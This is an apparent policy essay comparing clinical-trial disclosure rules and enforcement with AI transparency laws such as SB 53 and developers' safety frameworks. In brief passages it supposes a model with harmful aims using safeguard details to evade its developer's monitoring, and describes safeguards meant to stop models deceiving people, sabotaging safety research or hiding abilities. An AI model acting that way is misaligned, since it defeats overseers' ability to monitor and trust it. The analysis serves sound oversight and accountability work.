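Readers therefore treat every redacted report as a 51. Middling developers, who have a 50, gain one point by redacting, and the worst developers gain 21. Developers with a 70 would lose 19 points, so they don't want to redact. This outcome is stable, and almost half of the redactions are bogus even though every reader is suspicious.

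If only 20 developers have a real reason to redact, readers treat a redacted report as if it scored 45. Developers who score 50 would then rather publish, and only those who score 30 still hide their results. Unjustified redactions are therefore less rewarding when fewer redactions are justified.

This harms honest developers too. Readers treat a developer that scored 90 but has a real reason to redact as if it had scored 51. That developer would benefit if a trusted outsider could confirm its reason, and it might even pay for the check. Developers without a good reason could not get that confirmation, so readers could go back to treating their silence as bad news.

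Real readers are less careful than the ones in this example. Many don't open the report at all, and few know roughly how many redactions are justified, which makes withholding more attractive. But some people inside the company know the result, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report a violation. A hidden result can also do a company serious harm once it comes out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Still, a company might take that risk for five years of sales.

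A legal duty to publish makes it risky for a developer to post nothing. The developer then has an incentive to post a document that contains little information.

### What AI developers may withhold

SB 53 lets a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must say in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach.

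The duty to explain improves on European trial law, under which a sponsor has to justify a redaction only if a regulator asks. Anyone can see that an unexplained redaction is a violation. But a developer could write "removed to protect public safety" beside almost any test of a dangerous capability, and readers would be in the same position as in the example. California doesn't automatically receive the full text either. Its Attorney General would have to suspect something and then ask for it, whereas European regulators already have the unredacted trial documents they need on file.

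| Record | Grounds for withholding | What readers learn about the gap | Who has the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial documents in CTIS | Personal data, commercial confidentiality | Where the redaction is, usually without a reason | Sponsor and regulators |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The kind of information and the reason, as far as safety allows | Developer, for five years |
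| EU code of practice reports | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | Nothing, if the developer leaves the matter out of its summary | Developer and AI Office |

A more serious weakness is that developers seldom need to redact anything. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, and summaries leave things out. A developer that omits a worrying test has not redacted anything, so the duty to describe and justify redactions doesn't apply. If the omission makes the report misleading, the state could enforce the ban on false or misleading statements, but it would first have to learn that the test existed.

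Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a developer's outline for a law of this kind, is stricter on this point because it would require companies to identify and justify "any redactions or omissions". Applied literally, that would be unworkable, because no company can list everything it left out of a summary. It would be practical to require a developer to list every assessment it carried out under its own framework and say which ones the report omits. The outline is looser in another way, since it would also let companies withhold confidential business information, a wider category than trade secrets.

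The EU code depends even more on summaries, since only the AI Office receives the full reports. Signatories may remove from the public summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summaries should still describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. The full text therefore has a better custodian than in California, but the public may see less.

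Some of the secrecy is justified. Developers can test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it how to fix a failed laboratory step. Publishing the question and a correct answer would give out the help that the test was meant to measure. Even the score could help a would-be attacker choose which model to try. Details of a company's safeguards could help people get around them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model with harmful aims of its own might use such details to avoid the company's monitoring.

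Commercial secrets can be genuine too. The share of computing power that a company devotes to internal models could reveal its research strategy, and a rival that saw the share jump might speed up its own work. But Charnock and colleagues also discuss disclosures that would mainly embarrass a developer, such as an admission that its models work with little human oversight. They recommend high-level public summaries for any sensitive details, but concede that this cannot fully remove the worry about reputation. Outside readers may be unable to tell whether a summary omits details to protect a safeguard or to protect the company's image.

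Trial law is an imperfect model for AI. A legislature can require sponsors to publish every trial outcome with little risk to the public, because data such as blood pressure readings can't be used to make a weapon. Requiring developers to publish every AI test result would sometimes be dangerous. Some redactions under AI laws will therefore always be justified, and other developers can pass off unjustified redactions as justified ones.

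### Remedies

A fixed template would deal with omissions most directly. When a form has a box for each required fact, a developer has to fill it in, leave it visibly blank or mark it as redacted, and the last choice triggers the duty to explain. McCaslin and colleagues have already written a three-page template for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. Among other things, a developer would state

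- which results would show that a model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability
- which version of the model it tested, and whether safeguards were active
- how people performed on the same test, or why that comparison makes no sense
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed in any notable way.

The item on safeguards matters because a model that refuses to answer may look harmless until someone gets around the refusals. The last item comes closer than anything in SB 53 to covering how the company reached its decision.

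The template covers only one kind of test in one field, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. It also improves only the reporting, so a company could describe a poor test in full detail. AI tests go out of date much faster than the measures used in medicine. Charnock and colleagues note that the best models may already be close to getting nearly everything right on two popular tests of AI research skills. A law should therefore prescribe the questions developers must answer but let them choose the tests. New York's state office could do this by regulation. California's SB 53 has no comparable clause, but developers would probably use the same form in both states.

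A template can't establish whether a redaction is justified, so someone independent has to read the full text. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to a third party, such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement in the report. The third party could confirm that the reason for each redaction is genuine and that the hidden results support the company's conclusion. Readers would learn what matters most without seeing anything dangerous. Charnock and colleagues point to a working example, in which Anthropic shared internal documents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and answered its questions about the risks.

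The European experience suggests that giving regulators access to unredacted documents is not enough. Regulators can compare the public and full versions of trial documents, yet critics saw little sign that they challenged the redactions. They have thousands of trials to oversee and no duty to check each one. AI developers' reports would be easier to review. If ten large developers each published six reports a year and a reviewer spent a week on each report, one person would need a little over a year to read them all. These numbers are guesses, but a small office could do the work. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will be able to see unredacted documents. They will depend on developers for their fees, however, so it would help if the law required the auditors to give an opinion on every redaction.

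Release after a set time works best for secrets that expire. A planned training run, for example, is no longer a secret once the model is on sale. Instructions that would help someone make a pathogen remain dangerous, so they would need an exception to timed release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell regulators immediately how an internal model is related to its public ones, and tell the public after a short delay.

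The delay would have to be much shorter than in medicine. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so a trial result that appears 30 months late can still change how they use it. A developer may replace a model within a year. If a bad test result comes out after that, customers have already made their choices and the company has lost little by hiding it. Six months might be a sensible starting point for commercial secrets, with a right to ask for more time. SB 53 has no such mechanism, and after five years the developer may delete the full text, so the public might never see it.

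The ACT EU guidance has a similar gap. Under it, sponsors are expected to redact less in later versions of a document, as information loses its commercial value, but they aren't expected to restore what they removed from versions already published. If each redaction had an expiry date, the sponsor or developer would have to justify it again or publish the passage.

Version histories address another problem, unannounced edits. A drug company might register deaths as a trial's main outcome, find no effect, and then change the registry entry to a blood test that improved. The journal article and the latest entry would match, and only the older versions that ClinicalTrials.gov keeps would show the change.

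An AI developer could do the same with its safety framework. It might raise the level of danger at which it promises to withhold a model, shortly before releasing one that exceeds the old level. Because SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change, the model could be in use for weeks before the public learned of the change. The act has no comparable requirement for changes the company considers immaterial or for corrections to a published transparency report.

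An append-only history would make such edits visible. The developer, or preferably the state, would keep a public list of dated versions, adding new ones as they appear, and nobody could delete old ones. This would cost almost nothing, and outsiders would not have to save their own copies. A legislature could also close the 30-day gap by requiring companies to publish a change to the framework before they release any model under it.

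The same list could also help detect later changes to redacted text. A standard program can turn any file into a short string of characters, called a hash, which is completely different if even one comma changes. The developer would post the hash of the full report on the day it published the redacted one. It should first add random characters to the file so that outsiders could not use the hash to test guesses about a short redacted passage. If an auditor or court obtained the full text three years later, it could compute the hash again and check whether the developer had rewritten the report since. The hash would not show whether the original report was honest or had left out a test.

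## What raised compliance

Sponsors in the United States and Europe report more of their trial results than they used to. The FDA has never fined a sponsor, and European regulators had no power to fine anyone over trials on the older register, so other measures must explain most of the rise. Regulators and researchers sent reminders, journals and funders attached conditions to publication and funding, and members of parliament and campaigners named the institutions that were late in reporting.

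Researchers have tested reminders against a control group. For nearly every other measure, they have compared reporting before and after it began, or compared groups that also differed in other ways. Several measures often began at about the same time.

### Reminder emails in controlled tests

Maruani, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results*, ran a randomized trial of emails to sponsors that had posted no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. They selected 379 phase IV trials that had an American site, had stopped recruiting and had passed their primary completion date more than a year earlier. They emailed the people responsible for 190 of these trials, chosen at random, and did not email those responsible for the other 189.

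According to Applied Clinical Trials, the email used a survey as a "cover" for a reminder of the law. Recipients were told that the trial's completion date was over a year old and asked why they had not posted results. After three months, sponsors had posted results for 19 percent of the trials in the email group and 13 percent in the control group, a gap that chance could explain. After six months the figures were 24 and 14 percent, a gap that chance would seldom produce. For every ten emails, sponsors had posted about one result that would otherwise still have been missing at six months.

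Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, this trial is the best evidence that any measure raised reporting. But a reminder alone does little, since three quarters of the sponsors that received one had still posted nothing six months later. The senders had no authority over the sponsors, so reminders from a regulator might work better. Being asked why they had broken the law may also have embarrassed recipients, so the trial can't show how many had simply forgotten.

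A German registry called DRKS got a similar result for completing registration forms, which takes far less work than reporting results. Researchers use DRKS mainly for observational studies and for trials that don't involve drugs. It held several hundred unfinished registrations that the public could not see. According to TranspariMED, DRKS was already sending automatic reminders after two, four and eight weeks and then every six months. A 2023 study tested an additional email. According to the summary in *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards*, researchers had completed 11 percent of the registrations in the email group five weeks later, compared with 4 percent in the group that didn't get the email. Even with the email, about nine in ten registrations were still unfinished.

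Reminders probably work better early. The AEA RCT Registry's *Improving results reporting in research* describes a test of two versions of an email, run in late 2023 by a registry of social science experiments. Both versions told researchers that people who don't add their results within two years of a trial's end are far less likely ever to do so. If medical trials follow the same pattern, a reminder sent in the month of the deadline will achieve more than one sent three years later, when the team has moved on.

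### Letters from regulators

A Pre-Notice from the FDA is a stronger reminder because it comes from an authority, concerns one named trial and mentions fines. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, followed up the 57 Pre-Notices about missing results that the agency had sent by April 2021. By that August, more than 90 percent of the recipients had reported. Those that submitted results after the letter took a median of about three weeks. *The Importance of Clinical Trial Transparency and FDA Oversight*, which Califf wrote as FDA commissioner, also reported a rate above 90 percent after the agency had sent more than 100 Pre-Notices.

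Nobody compared the Pre-Notice recipients with similar sponsors that received no letter, so some of them might have posted their results anyway. The speed of the response suggests that few would have. In the control group of the 2014 trial, 14 percent of sponsors posted results in six months, a pace at which fewer than 2 percent would post in any three weeks. About 45 percent of the Pre-Notice recipients posted within three weeks. The two groups of trials differed, and the FDA chose which sponsors to notify, but those differences seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

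A formal Notice of Noncompliance seems to work even on sponsors that ignore the earlier Pre-Notice letter. Ramachandran and colleagues found that the first three recipients all reported their results within a month. Acceleron, the first of them, left its Pre-Notice unanswered for nine months, then submitted its results within 24 hours of the Notice, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Has Long Way to Go to Correct Trial Reporting Noncompliance*. It had presumably done most of the work already, since no company can prepare a full set of results tables from scratch in a day. Unlike the Pre-Notice, the Notice was public at the time and started the countdown to daily fines. Three cases are too few to show whether the publicity or the threat of fines mattered more.

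Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, studied 32 FDA cases and also found that Notices brought faster responses than Pre-Notices. They found a strong correlation between how promptly the agency wrote and how soon the sponsor complied. If they measured each sponsor's delay from the missed deadline, part of that correlation is automatic, because a sponsor can't answer a letter before it arrives. Still, their advice that the FDA write sooner fits the evidence from the social science registry.

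The FDA's March 2026 messages asked only for "voluntary compliance", so they were more like the 2014 emails than Pre-Notices. The agency does not appear to have published how many recipients then reported. Its only visible follow-up is a handful of formal letters, such as the two Russo reports from October.

The earlier evidence gives a rough range for the messages' possible effect. If the roughly 3,000 trials they concerned are the 29.6 percent of due trials without results, about 10,000 trials were due. An effect like that of the 2014 emails would add about 300 results over six months and raise the reporting rate from about 70 to 73 percent. An effect like that of Pre-Notices would add about 2,700 and nearly close the gap. The true effect is probably nearer the low end, because recipients of a message sent to 2,200 at once have little reason to think the agency is about to open a file on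 each of them. The FDA could have measured the effect at almost no extra cost by sending the messages in randomly chosen batches a few months apart.

### Contact by European regulators

For *Clinical trial regulation in Europe*, Bruckner (2022) asked regulators in ten countries what they had done about overdue trials on the older register. The EMA had begun emailing researchers whose results were overdue and sending each national regulator a list of the overdue trials in its country. Most of the regulators that replied then contacted the sponsors themselves.

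Belgium's regulator started with a list of 577 trials, and a year later sponsors had posted results for 258 of them, or 45 percent. At the pace of the 2014 control group, sponsors would have posted results for about 26 percent within a year without being asked, so the regulator's efforts added roughly 19 percentage points. The effect could well be larger, since many of Europe's overdue trials belonged to universities and hospitals that had ignored the rule for years.

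Denmark did better than Belgium. About 300 trials dating from 2017 onward lacked results when the Danish regulator stepped up contact with sponsors, who later posted results for about 230 of them, or 77 percent. The regulator tried every relevant contact for a trial and made sponsors acknowledge the publication policy when they applied to run a new one. Staff at the public units that monitor non-commercial trials in Denmark also helped researchers with the technical side of uploading. That help may explain much of the difference. But the Danish regulator gave no dates, so sponsors there may just have had longer to post results.

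Neither country had a control group, but Sweden offers a partial comparison. Of the seven national regulators whose actions Bruckner could establish, only Sweden's had not contacted sponsors systematically. It said it would give priority to assessing applications for new trials because the law sets strict deadlines for that work. This suggests that regulators, like sponsors, neglect tasks without a deadline. The regulators in France, Italy and Spain did not respond to questions, and 12 of the 15 large sponsors with the weakest records were in France and Italy. This fits the view that contact helps but doesn't prove it. A regulator that answers questions from outsiders may be better run in other ways, and Belgium and the Netherlands, whose regulators both contacted sponsors, each had one of the 15.

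Reporting across Europe followed a similar pattern. Sponsors had reported results for 49.5 percent of due trials in January 2018 and 70.2 percent in May 2021, a gain of about half a percentage point a month. By July 2022 the rate was 83.6 percent, so the pace had nearly doubled. Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues (2022) write in *European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting* that an open letter from 18 advocacy groups in 2021 prompted further joint action by the regulators, which would fit the timing of the faster rise.

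Europe had reached a reporting rate of 83.6 percent without fines, while the United States, with potential fines of $10,000 a day, was at about 70 percent in 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates Europe's lead, because the European rate leaves out trials with no recorded end date, whose results sponsors report less often. Even so, a list of overdue trials and staff to work through it seem to have raised compliance more than an unused power to fine.

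### Conditions on something the sponsor wants

Medical journals produced the fastest change on record. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors decided that, from 2005, its member journals would publish a trial only if the sponsor had entered it in a public registry, normally before the first patient enrolled. Zarin, Tse and Ide, who worked at ClinicalTrials.gov, found that the number of trials registered there rose 73 percent between May and October of that year, from 13,153 to 22,714, in under five months. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the committee's deadline fell in the middle of this period and nothing else of that size affected registration that summer.

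The journals' registration requirement worked because academic researchers need publications and because many leading journals imposed it together, so an author could not easily take the paper elsewhere. It was also easy to meet, since registering a trial means filling in a form and doesn't reveal whether the drug worked. The journals did not require authors to post results on a registry, and years later most trials on ClinicalTrials.gov still had no results posted. Journals also did not ensure that every paper gave its trial's registration number. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found the number in only 37 percent of the abstracts and 45 percent of the full papers from the trials it studied.

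Funders have similar power over universities and have mostly not used it. The NIH can withhold grants, but as of 2021 it had historically declined to take any enforcement action on its own, according to Ramachandran and colleagues. In 2017, when the new federal rule took effect, the NIH also began to make results reporting a term of its new grants, which may have had some effect anyway. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh cites a study he co-authored in which reporting improved after that date, particularly among NIH-funded trials. Because the rule and the grant terms began together, the study can't fully separate their effects, but a general rule alone wouldn't obviously improve reporting more for one funder's trials.

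France may provide a clearer test. By November 2026 a French ministry had cut funding to researchers who failed to register and report their trials, according to a headline on Bruckner's site. It is too early to measure the effect.

Drug companies care more about approvals than about grants. When the FDA approves a drug, it can order the company to run further trials, or the company can commit to them. Siebert and colleagues examined these obligations for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. Of 370 drugs, 59 had such obligations, covering 88 trials of safety or efficacy. Companies had completed 76 of these by the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, they had published results for 67 of the 76 somewhere and for 58 on ClinicalTrials.gov.

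Companies had posted results for 76 percent of the completed trials on the registry, not much above the 70 percent that the FDA found for due trials in general, and for 66 percent of all 88 trials they owed. They had posted results for 89 percent of the completed efficacy trials but only 65 percent of the safety trials. This difference is uncomfortable because regulators often order a safety trial when they have a specific worry. It might reflect the design of the studies rather than a wish to hide harm, but patients would want safety trials to have the higher reporting rate.

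The obligation is probably weak because the trial is due only after the company has its approval and is selling the drug. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies companies owe after approval are behind schedule or overdue. Siebert and colleagues also found long delays, especially for trials required under a law on medicines for children. They note that some delays are outside a company's control, for instance when too few patients enroll. Journal editors had much more leverage, because they could refuse a paper until the author met the condition.

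### A legal duty without fines

A law might also raise reporting without being enforced, because many institutions try to obey the law anyway. The California study covered 1,091 trials linked to seven of the state's universities, with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Of these, 46 percent had summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Other researchers had found a rate of 77 percent among trials whose results had to be reported under federal law or NIH policy. The study concludes that mandates seem to raise reporting even when nobody imposes a fine.

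The gap of 31 percentage points overstates the effect of the law. Trials under the federal mandate include many run by large companies, which report more than universities do under any rules. A better comparison would follow the same institutions under both kinds of rule. British universities offer roughly that comparison, and they reported far more of their trials on the European register than on the American one. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that the results they did post on the American register took 981 days on average. But the European duty was only a guideline without penalties at the time, and people in Britain were asking mainly about the European register.

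### Named pressure

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticized universities over missing trial results in an October 2018 report, then wrote to those with poor records. Campaign groups such as AllTrials had been pressing the issue for years, and the European tracker had opened in September 2018.

Dal-Ré and colleagues followed 49 large universities, hospitals and similar sponsors across Europe from January 2018 to May 2021. The number of due trials these sponsors had reported rose from 147 to 1,332, while the number they had registered grew by only a quarter. British institutions reported 564 of the additional trials, nearly half. In 2018 only two of the 14 British sponsors had reported more than 75 percent of their due trials. By 2021 all 14 had, and together they had reported 94 percent of theirs.

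Compliance among comparable sponsors in the rest of Europe rose from 8 to 43 percent over the same period. The EMA also emailed these sponsors and the tracker ranked them, but no parliament was pressing them in the same way. So some of the British rise would have happened without the committee. The remaining difference of about 50 percentage points is the best available estimate of what political pressure added, though a rough one, because Britain also had the most active campaigners. Dal-Ré and colleagues say only that campaigning and political interest "could" explain the British results.

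A few institutions outside Britain did just as well. KU Leuven in Belgium had reported results for 98 percent of its due trials, so a university could comply almost fully without a parliamentary inquiry. The public hospitals of Paris had reported results for only one trial, or 3 percent. They acted only after a report by French ministries recommended changes, and now promise to post all their results by 2028, according to Prescrire.

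Campaigners without political backing have achieved less. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that the group used data from the American tracker to contact 39 sponsors with serious gaps. Between December 2025 and March 2026, their compliance rose by an average of 2.17 percent. Several improved notably, while others did not change or got worse. Three months is a short time to report old trials. The group also had no comparison sponsors, so its outreach may not have caused even this small gain.

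The two campaigns probably had different results because of who was asking. A vice-chancellor who ignores a parliamentary committee risks being summoned to a public hearing, which is not a risk when ignoring a letter from students and activists. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* gives a similar account of the European tracker, in which publicity eventually led policymakers to demand change and institutions then improved quickly.

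### What European regulators did in 2026

Regulators announced the newest measures, which concern CTIS, on July 2, 2026, in reply to the health groups' letter about missing results. TranspariMED's *European Medicines Agency takes rapid action on missing clinical trial results* praises the speed of the response and lists two demands that the response left unresolved: showing publicly who had reported, and checking the documents' content. The table compares the European Medicines Agency's letter with the position Bruckner described in mid-November.

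| Measure | Regulators' letter, July 2026 | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to sponsors | Notices in CTIS, recently joined by emails | Notices go out before, on and after the due date; emails are optional for sponsors |
| Lists of overdue trials for national regulators | In place | In place |
| Public figures | Number of trials with results, by the end of the year | Share of due trials with missing results, published since September |
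| Guidance for sponsors | Revised handbook | Also a longer official Q&A, which covers trials that ended early |
| Public record of each sponsor's compliance | Not promised | None from the agency; outsiders in Poland are building one |
| Checks on content | A campaign to encourage better data | No sign of checks |
| Formal warnings after ignored reminders | Not mentioned | No sign of any |

The regulators delivered their main promises early, and in one case did better than they had promised. Anyone can judge them by the share of due trials with missing results, because it falls only if compliance improves. A count of published results would rise every year anyway as more trials end. The lists of overdue trials may matter even more, because only national regulators can enforce the law and one had told TranspariMED that it couldn't identify its overdue trials.

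The measures not yet taken would cost more or embarrass someone. TranspariMED suspects that some national regulators would prefer to keep their own performance out of public view. Checking documents requires staff, and the United States spends up to $14.5 million a year on it.

We can't attribute the recent fall in missing results on CTIS to the emails alone. TranspariMED and its allies wrote to all 30 national regulators over the summer, and a journalist working with them wrote to every company, university and hospital that had failed to report results as required. A sponsor might have heard from the registry, its regulator and a reporter within a few weeks. Sponsors have also had another year to learn the new system. The combination probably helped, but nobody can say which part was responsible.

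### Equivalents in the AI laws

None of the AI laws requires an authority to remind developers about records that are due. To send reminders, an authority needs a list of due records, which California doesn't have. New York will at least know whom to write to, because large developers must register there. A company planning to launch a flagship model won't forget when its transparency report is due, but a busy office might overlook records without an obvious trigger, such as those for the yearly review of a safety framework, a small change to its text or the quarterly summary of internal-use risks. An automatic email would cost little and would probably help.

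The laws also don't provide for a formal warning that names the record and the developer before a lawsuit. The Attorneys General of California and New York can send letters at any time, but they would have to issue any public finding, like the one that led Acceleron to act within a day, on their own initiative.

SB 53 requires the transparency report by the day of release, which is better timing than the FDA's orders for studies after approval, but no state law makes release depend on approval of the developer's documents. The European Commission has more leverage because Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That power could help enforce the full report to the AI Office, though it would be less useful for the public summaries, which come from a voluntary code.

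AI also has no equivalent of medical journals, which are private gatekeepers that nearly everyone in the field needs. Cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models could fill that role by refusing to list a model without a transparency report, and government purchasing offices could do so by refusing to buy one. Either requirement would be easy to check and would apply before the developer got the listing or contract. These requirements would have less effect on a developer that sells mainly through its own website.

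| Measure | Measured effect on trials | Evidence | Equivalent in AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder emails from researchers (US) | 24% posted results in six months, against 14% without an email | Randomized trial | None |
| FDA Pre-Notices | Over 90% of recipients reported, typically in about three weeks | Before and after; FDA chose the recipients | None required; Attorneys General may send warnings |
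| FDA Notices of Noncompliance | First three recipients all reported within a month | Before and after; very few cases | No formal public finding short of a lawsuit |
| Contact by national regulators | 45% of listed trials posted in Belgium, about 77% in Denmark | Before and after | None required; New York's registration would help |
| Journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials | Registrations rose 73% in five months | Before and after; registration only, not results | None |
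| Grant conditions (NIH) | Larger improvement among NIH-funded trials after 2017; size not given | Before and after, alongside a new federal rule | None |
| Trials owed after drug approval | 76% of completed trials on the registry | No comparison group | No approval needed for release; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Legal duty, fines unused | 77% reported, against 46% in a mostly different group of trials | Comparison of unlike groups | Yes, in all the laws |
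| Parliamentary and public pressure (UK) | 94% reported, against 43% in the rest of Europe | Comparison between countries | None in law; legislators could hold hearings |
| Campaigners' letters (US) | Average rise of 2.17% in three months | Before and after | None in law; watchdog groups already do this |
| EMA reminders, regulators' lists and published rate | Trials with no results document fell from 20% to under 10% | Before and after, alongside a campaign | None; California's yearly report covers incidents and won't name companies |

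## What AI developers have published since the laws took effect

So far, developers have had to comply with SB 53 without reminders, a public list of the records due or a formal warning. Eleven months after the act took effect, the best-known American developers all have a safety framework online. Most of the argument has been about what those companies leave out of their documents and whether they keep the promises they make there.

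### Missing and late documents

The most systematic evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks up to the summer of 2026, along with whatever each company published about its changes. The table covers eight of the twelve, leaving out Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver, which seem less likely to fall under SB 53.

The grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded companies from A to F on evidence gathered up to June 3. The framework grade is for a company's plans, and the risk assessment grade is for the testing it has done on its flagship models.

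| Developer | Framework documents, December 2025 to July 2026 | Public account of changes | Framework grade | Risk assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New compliance framework in December, revised three times; older Responsible Scaling Policy revised five times | Changelog for the first; for the second, a blog post on the largest revision and marked-up text for the others | B− | C+ |
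| OpenAI | New Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 | None needed for a first version | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Revised April 17 | List of changes | C | C+ |
| Meta | Revised April 7 | List of changes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Revised December 30 and June 30 | None | D | D− |
| Microsoft | Revised in February | List of changes | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | No new version since February 2025 | None needed | Not graded | Not graded |
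| NVIDIA | No new version since February 2025 | None needed | Not graded | Not graded |

Amazon and NVIDIA wrote their frameworks before California passed SB 53. If either has trained a model above the act's computing threshold, its framework must cover all ten subjects the act lists. Four other companies in the index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had not published a full framework. Outsiders can't easily tell whether SB 53 covers these four.

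The clearest apparent failure to publish is xAI's. Since January 1, the companies in the table have revised frameworks published before 2026 nine times, not counting Anthropic's compliance framework. Eight of the revisions came with some public account of the changes, but Zhu found none for the ninth, xAI's revision of June 30. That revision made 44 material changes and weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments. xAI replaced one of these commitments, a numerical limit on how often a model may be dishonest on a test called MASK, with a general statement about acceptable risk.

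If xAI is a large developer under SB 53 and did not publish a justification elsewhere within 30 days, it violated the act. It also did not explain its three earlier revisions, which it made before any law required an explanation.

Eight of nine is a high rate, but five of the nine revisions were Anthropic's. Of the five companies that revised a framework, four gave some account of every revision.

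Late publication is harder to establish. Forlini describes OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as the document that SB 53 requires, and OpenAI published it almost five months after the duty to publish took effect. But OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, and both the company and its critics treated it as binding in a dispute the following February. OpenAI was late only if the older framework left out something SB 53 requires.

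Nobody seems to have made a comparable list of transparency reports. The summary of the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on the act, by Ziosi and colleagues, describes the choices California faces but does not count how many developers have complied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described publishing test results in a model card or system card as having become "common practice", so large developers seldom release a flagship model without any document. OpenAI published a system card for each of the four 2026 releases that its critics have challenged. A report is more likely to be missing for a smaller model, or for an update that the developer did not consider substantial.

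### Thin content

Most of the published frameworks are vague where readers would most want detail. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. For example, its reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of the company's top executives. They found no procedure at xAI that connected a crossed danger threshold to the decision to release a model.

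The risk assessment grades are the closest available measure of what the transparency reports contain, although the reviewers also used companies' survey answers. No company scored above a C+. xAI received a D− and had no test data on whether its models could do AI research.

These grades are judgments about safety practice. SB 53 sets no minimum for the descriptions or summaries it requires, so a company could comply fully and still get a poor grade. A D is therefore better evidence that the legal duty is weak than that the developer broke it.

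Zhu's measure is closer to the purpose of the law because it tests whether a reader can find out what a company changed. For each revision, Zhu compared the old and new texts commitment by commitment and marked a change as material if, for instance, it altered a threshold, the strength of an obligation or what the company would disclose. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn of the change.

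Companies made 392 material changes across eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. They clearly identified 140 of these, or 36 percent. For another 134, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. They did not mention the remaining 118.

The omissions also favored the companies. The companies did not clearly identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not conclude that this was deliberate, since the people who write a changelog may be proudest of what they added. Either way, readers get too favorable a picture.

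Anthropic is otherwise the most open developer about its edits, and it publishes marked-up text for most revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It did not do so for its largest revision, in February 2026, which made 86 material changes. In the accompanying post, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its promises to pause development unilaterally, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Readers could not clearly identify 58 of the 86 changes from the post.

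SB 53 did not obviously make companies clearer about what they had changed. They failed to clearly identify 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions published before the act took effect and 67 percent in the five published after it. Eight revisions are too few to establish a trend, but the act gives developers no reason to do better on this point. It requires them to justify a change, and a company can comply by explaining the general thinking behind a revision without listing what it altered.

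Zhu's exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Anthropic's model Claude did the first round of coding under Zhu's rules, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the texts independently. When two other versions of Claude coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had identified a change fully or only partly. But their overall rates were within a few percentage points of Zhu's, so the finding that companies leave much of the change unclear does not depend on how those cases are coded.

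Developers can also take down earlier versions. Anthropic's compliance framework includes a changelog covering all four versions, but by the time Zhu looked, the company had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them. Readers therefore can't check the reported changes against the earlier texts.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 was that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. For models with that rating, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards,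 as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the safeguards in this case. It had written in the system card released with the model that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53, but called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the statement in the system card was meant to clarify it.

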